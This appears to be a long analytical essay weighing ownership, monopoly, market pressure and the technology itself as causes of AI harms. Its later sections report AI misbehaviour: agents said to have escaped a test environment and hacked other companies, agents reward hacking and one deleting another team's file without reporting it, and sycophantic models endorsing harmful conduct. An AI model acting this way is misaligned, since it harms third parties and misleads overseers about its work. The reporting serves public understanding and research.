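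Suppose two equally good kettles cost $20 and $23 on Amazon, and the seller of the more expensive one pays Amazon $2 per sale to list it first. A shopper who trusts the ranking and buys the first kettle overpays by $3, of which Amazon collects $2 and the seller keeps $1. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, suggested that shoppers may keep clicking inferior results because they rely on the platform to choose for them. They therefore defined a platform's dominance as its ability to disregard some of its information about products and sellers and still make a profit.

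This definition is useful because a regulator could check it. For example, a regulator could rank kettles using Amazon's own data on prices, reviews and returns, then compare that ranking with the order shoppers see, which may be different. Outsiders cannot currently make this comparison reliably, so O'Reilly and colleagues want platforms to disclose the operating metrics they use to allocate attention.

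Without such disclosures, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. *Rich-Get-Richer* (2025) compared the earnings of creators associated with different social platforms on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly. Earnings were more evenly spread among creators on some platforms, especially Twitter, than on others. Ranking algorithms might be the reason, but the platforms also have different audiences and customs about paying creators, and the study could not separate these causes.

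Charging for a good position also doesn't prove that a company is dominant. Food manufacturers pay supermarkets for shelf space, yet supermarkets compete fiercely in many places. The kettle example also depends on the claim that shoppers would leave Amazon if they knew what the ranking cost them and had somewhere equally convenient to go. If that claim is true, it supports the weak version of the governance explanation, because the same algorithm could have put the cheaper kettle first.

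### When a fine is worth paying

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated the decision to break a law as a calculation. A penalty deters a company only if the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the company's gain. If a practice earns $10 billion and the company has a one-in-four chance of paying a penalty, the penalty must be more than $40 billion to deter the company.

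Customers can punish a company as well. If *G* is the gain from a practice, *p* the chance of a penalty, *F* its size and *R* the business lost when customers object, the company profits from the practice whenever

$$G > pF + R$$

Market power makes *R* smaller. The threat of losing users might make a company behave well even under weak laws. When users can't easily leave, only *pF* deters the company, which is why monopoly and weak penalties belong in the same explanation.

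Meta's settlement over teenagers' mental health shows how difficult this calculation is in practice. The maximum of $18.59 billion over ten years is about $1.9 billion a year, or 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion and a little over 2% of its operating profit. Meta can clearly afford that. But deterrence depends on how the penalty compares with what the company gained from the practice, and a penalty that is small relative to the whole company may still be large relative to that gain.

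Nobody outside Meta knows that gain, but research on advertising gives a rough idea of its scale. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues estimated in *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual revenue from U.S. youth* (2023) that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. At that rate, it would earn $48 billion over ten years, and the maximum settlement is 39% of that total. In hindsight, the disputed practices lost money unless they produced about two fifths of Instagram's revenue from minors.

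If Meta's executives had thought, before anyone sued, that there was a one-in-four chance of eventually paying $18.59 billion, the expected cost would have been only $4.6 billion, and the practices would have needed to bring in only a tenth of the revenue to be worthwhile. Delay makes the practices more attractive still. At an interest rate of 8%, ten equal annual payments totaling $18.59 billion are worth about $12.5 billion on the day they are agreed. These figures are crude because they count revenue instead of profit, leave out Facebook, and exclude the value of teenagers who stay on Instagram as adults. But they show why a penalty that looks severe when a company finally pays it may have deterred very little when executives made the decision.

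Large penalties have not always worried investors. Facebook's shares rose in July 2019 on news that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, had approved a $5 billion privacy fine against the company. Facebook had already warned investors to expect a fine of about that size. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner who voted against the settlement, objected that it left Facebook's business model intact and might let the company keep a profit from breaking the rules.

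But none of this requires a monopoly. Weak penalties are, if anything, a worse problem at small companies. A chatbot start-up with $50 million in the bank cannot pay more than $50 million, even if its product does $1 billion of damage. Steven Shavell described this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Meta has the money to pay, so a court or legislature that wanted to deter it could make the penalty larger or easier to impose.

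### What American courts have found

The three main American monopoly cases against Google and Meta are the best available evidence about whose profits are protected from competition. The government won most of its claims in two of the cases and lost the third.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general internet search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google handled about 90% of American searches, and in 2021 it paid more than $26 billion to companies such as Apple to be the default search engine. Mehta found that these contracts shut rivals out of much of the market, and that Google had raised advertising prices without worrying that advertisers would go elsewhere. He later declined to break the company up. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states cross-appealed the following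 month.

The second case concerned the software that websites use to sell advertising space. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets, one for the tools publishers use to manage that space and one for the exchanges where it is auctioned. Google had also tied the two products, so publishers who wanted full access to its exchange had to use its tools. For years it kept about 20% of each sale on the exchange, and competition did not force that share down. Brinkema rejected a third claim, about the tools advertisers use. Google said it would appeal the part it had lost.

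The case against Meta failed largely because it came late. The FTC sued in 2020 to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, not just in the past. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat as the only sizeable competitor. But by 2025, looking at posts from friends took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Most of the rest went on videos and other material from strangers, much like what people watch on TikTok.

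Boasberg also looked at what people did when an app became unavailable. After India banned TikTok in 2020, many users moved to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. TikTok's brief shutdown in the United States in January 2025 had a similar effect. He concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Meta, and that including TikTok alone was enough to defeat the FTC's case. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

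The ruling does not refute Srinivasan, because Meta could have had a monopoly in 2014 and lost it later. But anyone who blames monopoly for something Meta did in 2025 has to explain why a court, after a long trial, found that people had alternatives. The Google rulings support the monopoly explanation more, since they confirm that illegal conduct helped protect the company's profits. But they concern injuries to rivals, publishers and advertisers, and neither judge had to decide whether the same profits made Google's AI more harmful to the public.

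### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Google and Meta built their advertising businesses before the current generation of AI. If the market for AI models tends towards monopoly, the same problem will appear at companies that are still competing.

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, and two companies would split that quantity into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the condition is

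$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

Railways are the usual example of a natural monopoly, because a second track between the same towns is expensive to build and may carry few extra passengers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, saw the same features in AI. Training a leading model is very expensive, while answering one more question is comparatively cheap. They also thought an early leader might extend its lead, since more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more users.

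On this view, if only one or two models exist for a particular kind of task, every product built on them inherits their flaws. With more competition, some developers might offer less biased models or better privacy to win customers. Bias and loss of privacy, which people usually blame on the technology, could therefore result partly from market structure.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disputed most of this. They accepted that training costs are high but thought them small relative to the market. In their illustration, a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering users' questions, and earns more than $10 billion. If two companies each trained a model and split the same users, the total cost would be $7 billion instead of $6 billion, about 17% more. That technically still meets the definition of a natural monopoly, but the added cost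 is modest for giving users a choice, and far less than a second railway would add.

Their main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. Capabilities also rise slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends far less ends up only somewhat behind. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it.

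Goldstein and Salib also doubted that user data gives the leader a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models largely by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, for example in mathematics or programming, and rewarding successful attempts. This requires good problems and a lot of computing power, but not hundreds of millions of customers.

Finally, they argued that a little market power may be good, because a company that expected rivals to copy its work immediately would have less reason to pay for it. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that patenting by British companies rose with competition up to a point and then fell. In AI, a laboratory might earn high profits for a few months before cheaper models catch up, which would reward the invention without shielding the laboratory from competition for long. The argument assumes that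 faster progress is good for the public, and people who worry that developers are moving too quickly to make their models safe would consider some of that speed harmful.

The market for models in late 2026 looks much as Goldstein and Salib expected. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in October, but by mid-November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Customers who need the best model still have few suppliers, but those suppliers keep overtaking one another. Customers who can accept a somewhat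 weaker model have a much cheaper option.

The cheap follower in this case came from the world's largest cloud company, which points to the main gap in the argument. Goldstein and Salib deliberately considered only the market for models, leaving out chips and cloud computing, which they acknowledged are considerably more concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman cited estimates from around 2023 that Nvidia sold between 80% and 95% of the graphics chips used for AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured them, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to print the smallest circuits. Nvidia has since kept its gross margin above 70%, which is hard to do in a market with strong competition. Google and Amazon, both established companies, have begun to challenge Nvidia with their own chips.

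Cloud customers find it hard to switch providers. Moving can mean rewriting software, retraining staff and paying a fee to take data out, and some businesses told researchers that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year, and that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market. A developer that rents computing power from one of these companies can compete vigorously with other model developers and still hand much of its revenue to its cloud provider.

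A central argument of *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is that large technology companies can profit from AI models made by other developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google collect money each time someone uses a model on their computers. When DeepSeek's cheap model caused Nvidia's shares to fall by nearly 17% in one day in January 2025, shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The AI Now Institute interpreted this as a sign that cheaper models help the companies that already have the customers. Google can put its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine, and Microsoft can add an assistant to office software that businesses already pay for.

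Both sides can therefore be right about different markets. In a review of existing research, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) likewise notes that competing models may depend on the same chips, cloud or route to customers. It is unclear how much harm to the public comes from those layers. An expensive chip raises the cost of every AI product, and a cloud company with captive customers can overcharge them or favour its own models. Neither gives a developer much reason to release a chatbot that offers dangerous advice. The developers of the best-known chatbots compete hard for users. Concentration in the cloud could also make harmful models easier to stop, since a regulator would need the cooperation of only a few companies.

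## The case for market pressure as the cause

If Zuckerberg gave up his extra votes and a court split Meta into three companies, each company would still need to make money and would have two more rivals than Meta has now. Proponents of the market-pressure explanation expect that most of the harm would continue.

People who blame market pressure point to two mechanisms. The profit motive gives any owner a reason to want a profitable practice, even if it hurts people. Competition also pushes reluctant owners to adopt such practices, since a company that holds back may lose customers, staff or investors to one that doesn't. Turning a developer into a charity would remove the profit motive but might leave the pressure from competition.

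### Fears about capitalism

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the argument its best-known form in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). Elon Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up destroying civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies already behaved like that machine. The people who run them can ask whether a plan is a good idea, but the market doesn't reward them for asking. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

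In a 2021 interview, excerpted on the blog kottke.org in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would worry much less about new technology if every country worked like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income.

This thought experiment is mostly about how much people stand to lose. A Danish company might replace its translators with AI as quickly as an American one, but the Danish translators would keep their health care. If Chiang is right, governments could prevent a good deal of harm without changing the companies or who controls them.

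Tim O'Reilly, who also worked on the theory of attention rents, explained in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023) why executives and directors so rarely restrain their companies. Their companies pay them in stock options, which reward them for the profits they are meant to keep in check. This counts against the founder-control explanation, because a hired chief executive with a large stock award wants much the same thing as a founder and has less freedom to sacrifice profit.

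The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) tried to make Chiang's idea more precise in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, which sorts complaints about AI into two groups. It classes mixing up facts and falling for simple tricks as technical problems. It treats who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether developers take publishers' content as questions of incentives. In one example, a medical practice could use the same AI assistant to give each doctor more time with patients, or to give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four.

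The best evidence for blaming how AI companies are run, rather than the technology, is Apertus. Swiss public institutions built this model on existing public computers running on hydropower, using only data licensed for AI. So developers do not have to take data without permission to build a model. But Apertus is far less capable than the leading commercial models, and a company that accepted the same limits might lose its customers.

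Neither Chiang nor Schneier and Sanders blame market pressure alone. In 2017 Chiang was more worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence. The Berkman Klein Center's *The fight against AI datacenters is important* (2026) quotes Schneier and Sanders calling the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies the greatest existential risk facing society. They propose reforms including stronger antitrust enforcement and a legal duty to people other than majority shareholders. The case for antitrust enforcement is weaker if competition itself drives a harm.

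Chiang also claimed that fears of a runaway AI reflect Silicon Valley's own habits and not a real threat. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected in a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that companies and superintelligent AIs might both pursue a single goal at the expense of everything else people value, but he did not see how the resemblance made the AI any less dangerous. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he argued, but that doesn't show that fusion power is impossible. He also pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the worry before technology billionaires took it up, so it could hardly be a reflection of the billionaires themselves.

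Alexander's objection works against Chiang's dismissal of AI risk, but not against the claim that market pressure explains what companies do now. One of his own examples supports that claim. He wrote that everyone who works at Facebook knows that people value time with friends away from a screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

### Sycophancy as a hard case

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, does not fit neatly into either of Schneier and Sanders' groups. They list it as a technical problem but say it happens because developers choose to train models that please people.

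A chatbot's tendency to flatter users could plausibly start with its training method and persist because of market pressure. Developers commonly train a model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and people often prefer the answer that agrees with them. Even a charity using this method could produce a flattering model without wanting one. Removing the flattery takes research time and may make the chatbot less pleasant to use, so a company whose rivals offer a friendlier product might decide that the work isn't worth it.

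Comparing sycophancy across tasks would not show whether market pressure or the technology causes it. A programmer whose assistant praises broken code finds out when the program fails, but someone whose chatbot wrongly agrees that their family is being unreasonable may never find out. Market pressure should therefore make sycophancy worse in personal advice than in programming. The technology should have the same effect, because AI companies can check code automatically but have to rely on people's opinions to judge advice.

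A better comparison would keep the task the same and change the incentive. If one company charged businesses per task and also ran a public app that earned more the longer people talked, using similar models for both, a difference in flattery would suggest that the business model was the cause. If a public developer trained on similar ratings and its models flattered users just as much, the training method would be the more likely cause. Founder control and monopoly would add little to either explanation, since pleasing users is profitable under almost any owner, and more so when users can easily leave.

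### A race in which safety costs time

Competition can make a developer less careful even if an accident would hurt the developer too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes this argument with a simple mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Only the winner builds an AI, so only its precautions matter. The AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

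A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, equally likely. When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little.

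Suppose there are *n* teams, all equally careful, and none knows how capable anyone is. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is an extra *ε* of disaster risk in the races it would have won anyway, which is one race in *n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

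$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team expects to win less often, so it bears less of the risk created by its own carelessness.

The model's results change if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability will cut corners if it is weak and be careful if it is strong. If every team's capability is public, the leader will be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is dangerous. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

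| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With a single team the risk would be zero, since it would have nobody to beat. Reducing enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 would also lower the risk with five teams that know nothing from 60% to 20%.

Two of these patterns have exceptions. Adding teams can slightly reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. Making everyone's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own when enmity and the importance of skill are both low. Having no team know any team's capability, including its own, is never riskier than either alternative.

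The percentages mean little, since nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions the argument needs. One is that the winner takes everything. If followers can catch up cheaply, as Goldstein and Salib argued, then second place is worth a lot and teams have less reason to take risks to finish first. Another is that safety precautions only slow a team down. A developer whose customers or insurers insisted on precautions might win because of them.

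Enmity can be personal as well as commercial. Two companies may want to beat each other because the winner gets the customers, but their leaders may also dislike or distrust each other. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left, started a rival company and sued OpenAI. If personal hostility makes founders take risks that a hired manager would avoid, the model also supports the founder-control explanation.

The results mostly count against monopoly as the cause. Splitting one developer into five would normally make the race more dangerous, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge.

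### What people inside the companies say

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control. The letter said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Later proposals for legislation took this idea further.

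The letter had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In an early count, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google (about 2%). The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was missing.

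Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared AI developers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both be better off cooperating but each gains by betraying the other. The developers might all prefer to slow down together, but any that slowed down alone could lose its position.

The signatories know the industry well, and many hold stock that a slowdown might make less valuable. But an executive who says that rivals leave no choice is also excusing a decision, and a company that already leads might gain from a rule that slows everyone. Most employees did not sign, though some may have been reluctant to do so in public. The letter is good evidence that senior people feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence of what they would do without it.

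Amodei signed even though Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, which in principle leaves them free to put caution before profit. If they still feel unable to slow down, then secure control does not protect a company from market pressure. Outside investors can stop supplying money and customers can buy a different model, no matter how many votes the founders hold.

OpenAI's experience that month suggests that a leading developer can pause training on its own despite market pressure, at least briefly and after an alarming failure. Its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

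The letter also mentions countries. A government may race to build AI for military reasons even if nobody expects to profit, so capitalism, which Chiang blamed, may not be the only cause. Companies could not easily cooperate either. Geoff Penington, a signatory at OpenAI, pointed out that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues, since agreements between rivals to hold back are generally suspect under competition law.

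### When more competition means more harm

In *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969), the economist James Buchanan considered a monopolist whose product hurts people who neither make nor buy it. Economists usually object to monopolists because they sell too little at too high a price, but lower sales may be a good thing when the product is harmful.

Suppose buyers will take *Q* units of a product at a price of *P* = 100 − *Q*. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $40 of harm to outsiders. Competing companies would drive the price down to $20 and sell 80 units. A monopolist would instead choose the quantity that maximises its profit:

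$$(100 - Q - 20) \times Q$$

Profit is largest at 40 units, which sell for $60 each. The best quantity for society is also 40, because the 40th buyer values the product at $60, which equals the cost of producing that unit plus the harm it does to outsiders.

The last column below shows the value of the product to buyers, minus the cost of making it and the harm to outsiders.

| Market | Units sold | Price | Harm to outsiders | Net benefit to society |
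|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 80 | $20 | $3,200 | $0 |
| Monopoly | 40 | $60 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Competition with a $40 tax | 40 | $60 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Monopoly with a $40 tax | 20 | $80 | $800 | $600 |

Breaking up the monopolist doubles the harm and wipes out the net benefit. If the government also taxes each unit by the amount of harm it does, competition produces the same net benefit as the monopoly did, and the public collects $1,600 in tax that would otherwise be the monopolist's profit. But if the monopoly remains, the same tax makes things worse, because the company was already selling the right amount and now sells too little. Buchanan was mainly criticizing the standard advice to tax pollution at its full social cost without considering whether the polluter is a monopoly.

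In this example the monopolist's choice is exactly right, which would be a coincidence in practice. With this demand and cost, society gains from the break-up if the harm is below $20 a unit and loses if it is higher. Sellers of nearly harmless products should face competition, but a very harmful product needs a tax or a ban whether or not its seller has rivals.

Buchanan's reasoning is harder to apply to the many technology products that are free, because a dominant company doesn't restrict their use by raising the price. A company that earns advertising money from a social network wants people to use it more, whether or not it has competitors. The reasoning applies more directly to paid services, such as a tool that generates fake reviews or an AI model that makes fraud cheaper.

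Competition may also change how harmful each unit is. In the example, each unit does $40 of damage whoever sells it. If rivals made a safer version that did only $20, they could sell 80 units and cause the same $1,600 of harm as the monopolist. With these numbers, competition reduces total harm only if it cuts the harm per unit by more than half. Srinivasan argues that Facebook's surveillance grew as its rivals disappeared, which implies that competition affects the harm per user.

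### Users who wish the product did not exist

Competition is supposed to help people because they can reject products that make them worse off. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested whether social media users can do this. They ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake to give the students a reason to answer honestly.

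The researchers first measured how much four weeks of access to TikTok or Instagram was worth to each student if everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much access would be worth if fewer other students on campus used the app. Finally, they asked how much money students would want in return for turning the app off for everyone on campus, including themselves. Students who liked the idea could name a negative amount, meaning they would pay for it to happen.

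*Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers' later summary, reports that TikTok users valued their own access at an average of $55, which fell to $39 with fewer users on campus. But the same users would have paid an average of $24 to have TikTok turned off for the whole campus. Including students who did not use TikTok raised that average to $43. A 2023 working-paper version estimated that 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the app existed.

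A typical user would lose $55 by leaving TikTok while others stayed, but gain $24 if everyone left. Being off TikTok is therefore worth $79 less (55 + 24) when everyone else uses it than when nobody does, and this difference is why users stay. When the researchers asked students why they used an app they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

Students felt trapped by both TikTok and Instagram, which compete with each other and have different owners. This supports the market-pressure explanation. A company can attract users by making life worse for people without an account, and one that refused to do so might lose users to its rival. This may be why Bursztyn and colleagues thought their evidence particularly supported regulating the features that penalise non-users. It may also explain why some terms of Meta's settlement over teenagers depend on what its rivals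 do.

The experiment covered only four weeks and only college students, who are unusually likely to share a social life on a single app. Students who wanted TikTok gone from campus could also expect to keep Instagram, so the results don't show how they would feel about losing every social network. They also don't show that competition created the trap. A single dominant network could produce the same fear of missing out, perhaps more strongly. The evidence shows only that having a second popular app is not enough to free people from the first.

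### When rivals can compete on safety

Supporters of stronger competition policy have a good reply, which is that companies can compete by being safer. In *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement* (2022), the psychiatrist James Niels Rosenquist, the economist Fiona Scott Morton and the law professor Samuel Weinstein argued that if people had more choice of social media, some platform would try to be the least addictive. It might publish measures of its quality, seek good ratings from independent reviewers or advertise to parents. In an earlier article for ProMarket, they mentioned Volvo, which sells cars on their safety, and Disney, which sells programmes that parents trust.

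They also wanted courts to stop treating greater use of a product as evidence that consumers benefit. That inference is reasonable for most products, because people buy more of what they like, but someone may use an addictive product more and be worse off. A platform should therefore not be able to defend a merger merely by showing that people spent more time on it afterwards.

Companies compete on safety only if customers notice the harm, bear enough of it themselves and can switch. Rosenquist and colleagues acknowledged that users of social media can't easily observe what it does to their mental health, so platforms compete on how good the content seems. A safer network that charged a subscription would look like an expensive copy of a free one. A network that made its app less compelling would sell fewer advertisements, and its board might object.

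Buchanan's example is most relevant to the second condition. Suppose a safer chatbot costs $5 more a month and prevents $20 of harm. If $8 of that harm would have fallen on users, they have a reason to pay for the safer one. If only $2 would have fallen on users and the other $18 on strangers, most users will buy the cheaper chatbot even if they fully understand the risk. Volvo is known largely for protecting the people inside the car, who are also the people choosing it. But a chatbot that helps a fraudster write convincing letters harms somebody else, and the fraudster will not pay extra for a version that refuses.

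Switching apps is difficult when friends all use the same one, and addiction makes it harder. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) reports an estimate by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that addiction accounts for about a third of social media use. People may stay on an app they know is bad for them even when another is available.

The three conditions explain why competition seems to fix some AI problems and not others. A lawyer whose AI model invents a court case will probably discover the mistake, suffer the embarrassment and try another model. Developers therefore have a strong reason to fix such errors, and Schneier and Sanders agree that companies have made progress on mixed-up facts. Flattery is harder to notice, so people may not want to switch even though switching is easy. In the disaster that Armstrong and colleagues modelled,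 most victims would be people who never chose the product.

Information can help with the first condition. If a trusted organisation tested chatbots for flattery and published the results, companies could advertise good scores, and parents or employers could choose accordingly. Competition would then help reduce flattery, which it may currently encourage. But information doesn't give customers a reason to pay for a stranger's safety, and even a well-informed student who quits TikTok alone is still $79 worse off than if many others had quit too.

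## The case for AI itself as the cause

A charity with no shareholders and no rivals could still build a model that does something nobody there wanted. People who see AI itself as the cause believe that many harms arise this way. To support that explanation for a particular harm, they need to show either that the harm recurs under different owners and market structures, or that developers did not choose it and cannot readily remove it.

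The recurrence of a harm among commercial developers is weak evidence that AI itself is the cause, because market pressure could also produce it. Intentions are hard for outsiders to establish. Whether a company can "readily" remove a harm is a matter of degree, because it can remove almost any harm by withdrawing the product.

A harm can also involve AI without being caused by AI itself. Some companion chatbots become intimate with minors, and some pricing algorithms keep prices high, but in both cases a company decided to deploy the system and could have set limits.

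### Flattery from many developers

Researchers have measured sycophancy in many AI models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11: four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek. On about 3,000 requests for everyday advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. When users described harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, 47% of the answers that took a position endorsed it.

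Founder control is a poor explanation for the flattery shared by chatbots from Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek, because Zuckerberg controls Meta, a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Market pressure is a better explanation, because people liked the flattery. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that had been made either flattering or critical. Those who got the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. The researchers concluded that market forces alone were unlikely to solve the problem.

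Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, provides some evidence from outside the market. Parikh asked 106 models from more than 20 developers about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers, and made them answer yes or no. When the user had already settled on an option, the models agreed that it was the better choice 24 percentage points more often than when the user asked neutrally, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh tested both options in every decision, so the models' own preferences cancel out.

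Parikh also put the questions to four sets of models whose developers publish copies from different stages of training. Three of the sets come from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. In all four, the models deferred more to a stated preference after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a system that continues text into an assistant. In the institute's OLMo 3.1, the effect rose from 19 to 42 points when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The higher figure is well above the average for all 106 models, even though the institute has no subscribers to keep.

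This is good evidence that common training methods produce sycophancy even without commercial pressure, but it is not conclusive. The institute's training data include text generated by other developers' models, which may have passed on some of the sycophancy. Agreeing with someone about a cat's name also does little harm. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, objected that researchers measure sycophancy in several different ways without checking how people perceive the answers. Cheng and colleagues' experiments partly answer that objection because they measured how flattery affected the people who received it.

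### Agents that cheat

A company might tolerate sycophancy because it pleases customers, but no owner has much reason to want an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using other software) to cheat at its task. Developers often train agents by having a program score each attempt. Some agents learn to raise the score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, and the customer gets a job that only looks finished.

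In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 settings and repeated every variant five times. In one case, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds figures for Anthropic and Musk's Grok.

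Artificial Analysis measured a different fault in the autumn of 2026. It counted how often each model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the factual questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

| Company | Who holds power over the board | Cheating by agents | Wrong guesses instead of admitting ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-profit foundation | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
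| Anthropic | Founders hold most votes, but a trust picks most directors | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | — |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Google has the worst figure in one column and the best in the other, while OpenAI has the reverse. Ownership cannot easily explain both results. Part of the contrast may come from comparing different Google models, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is cheaper and from an earlier generation. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai also cheated a lot. Nvidia has enormous profits and no controlling founder, while Moonshot and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers.

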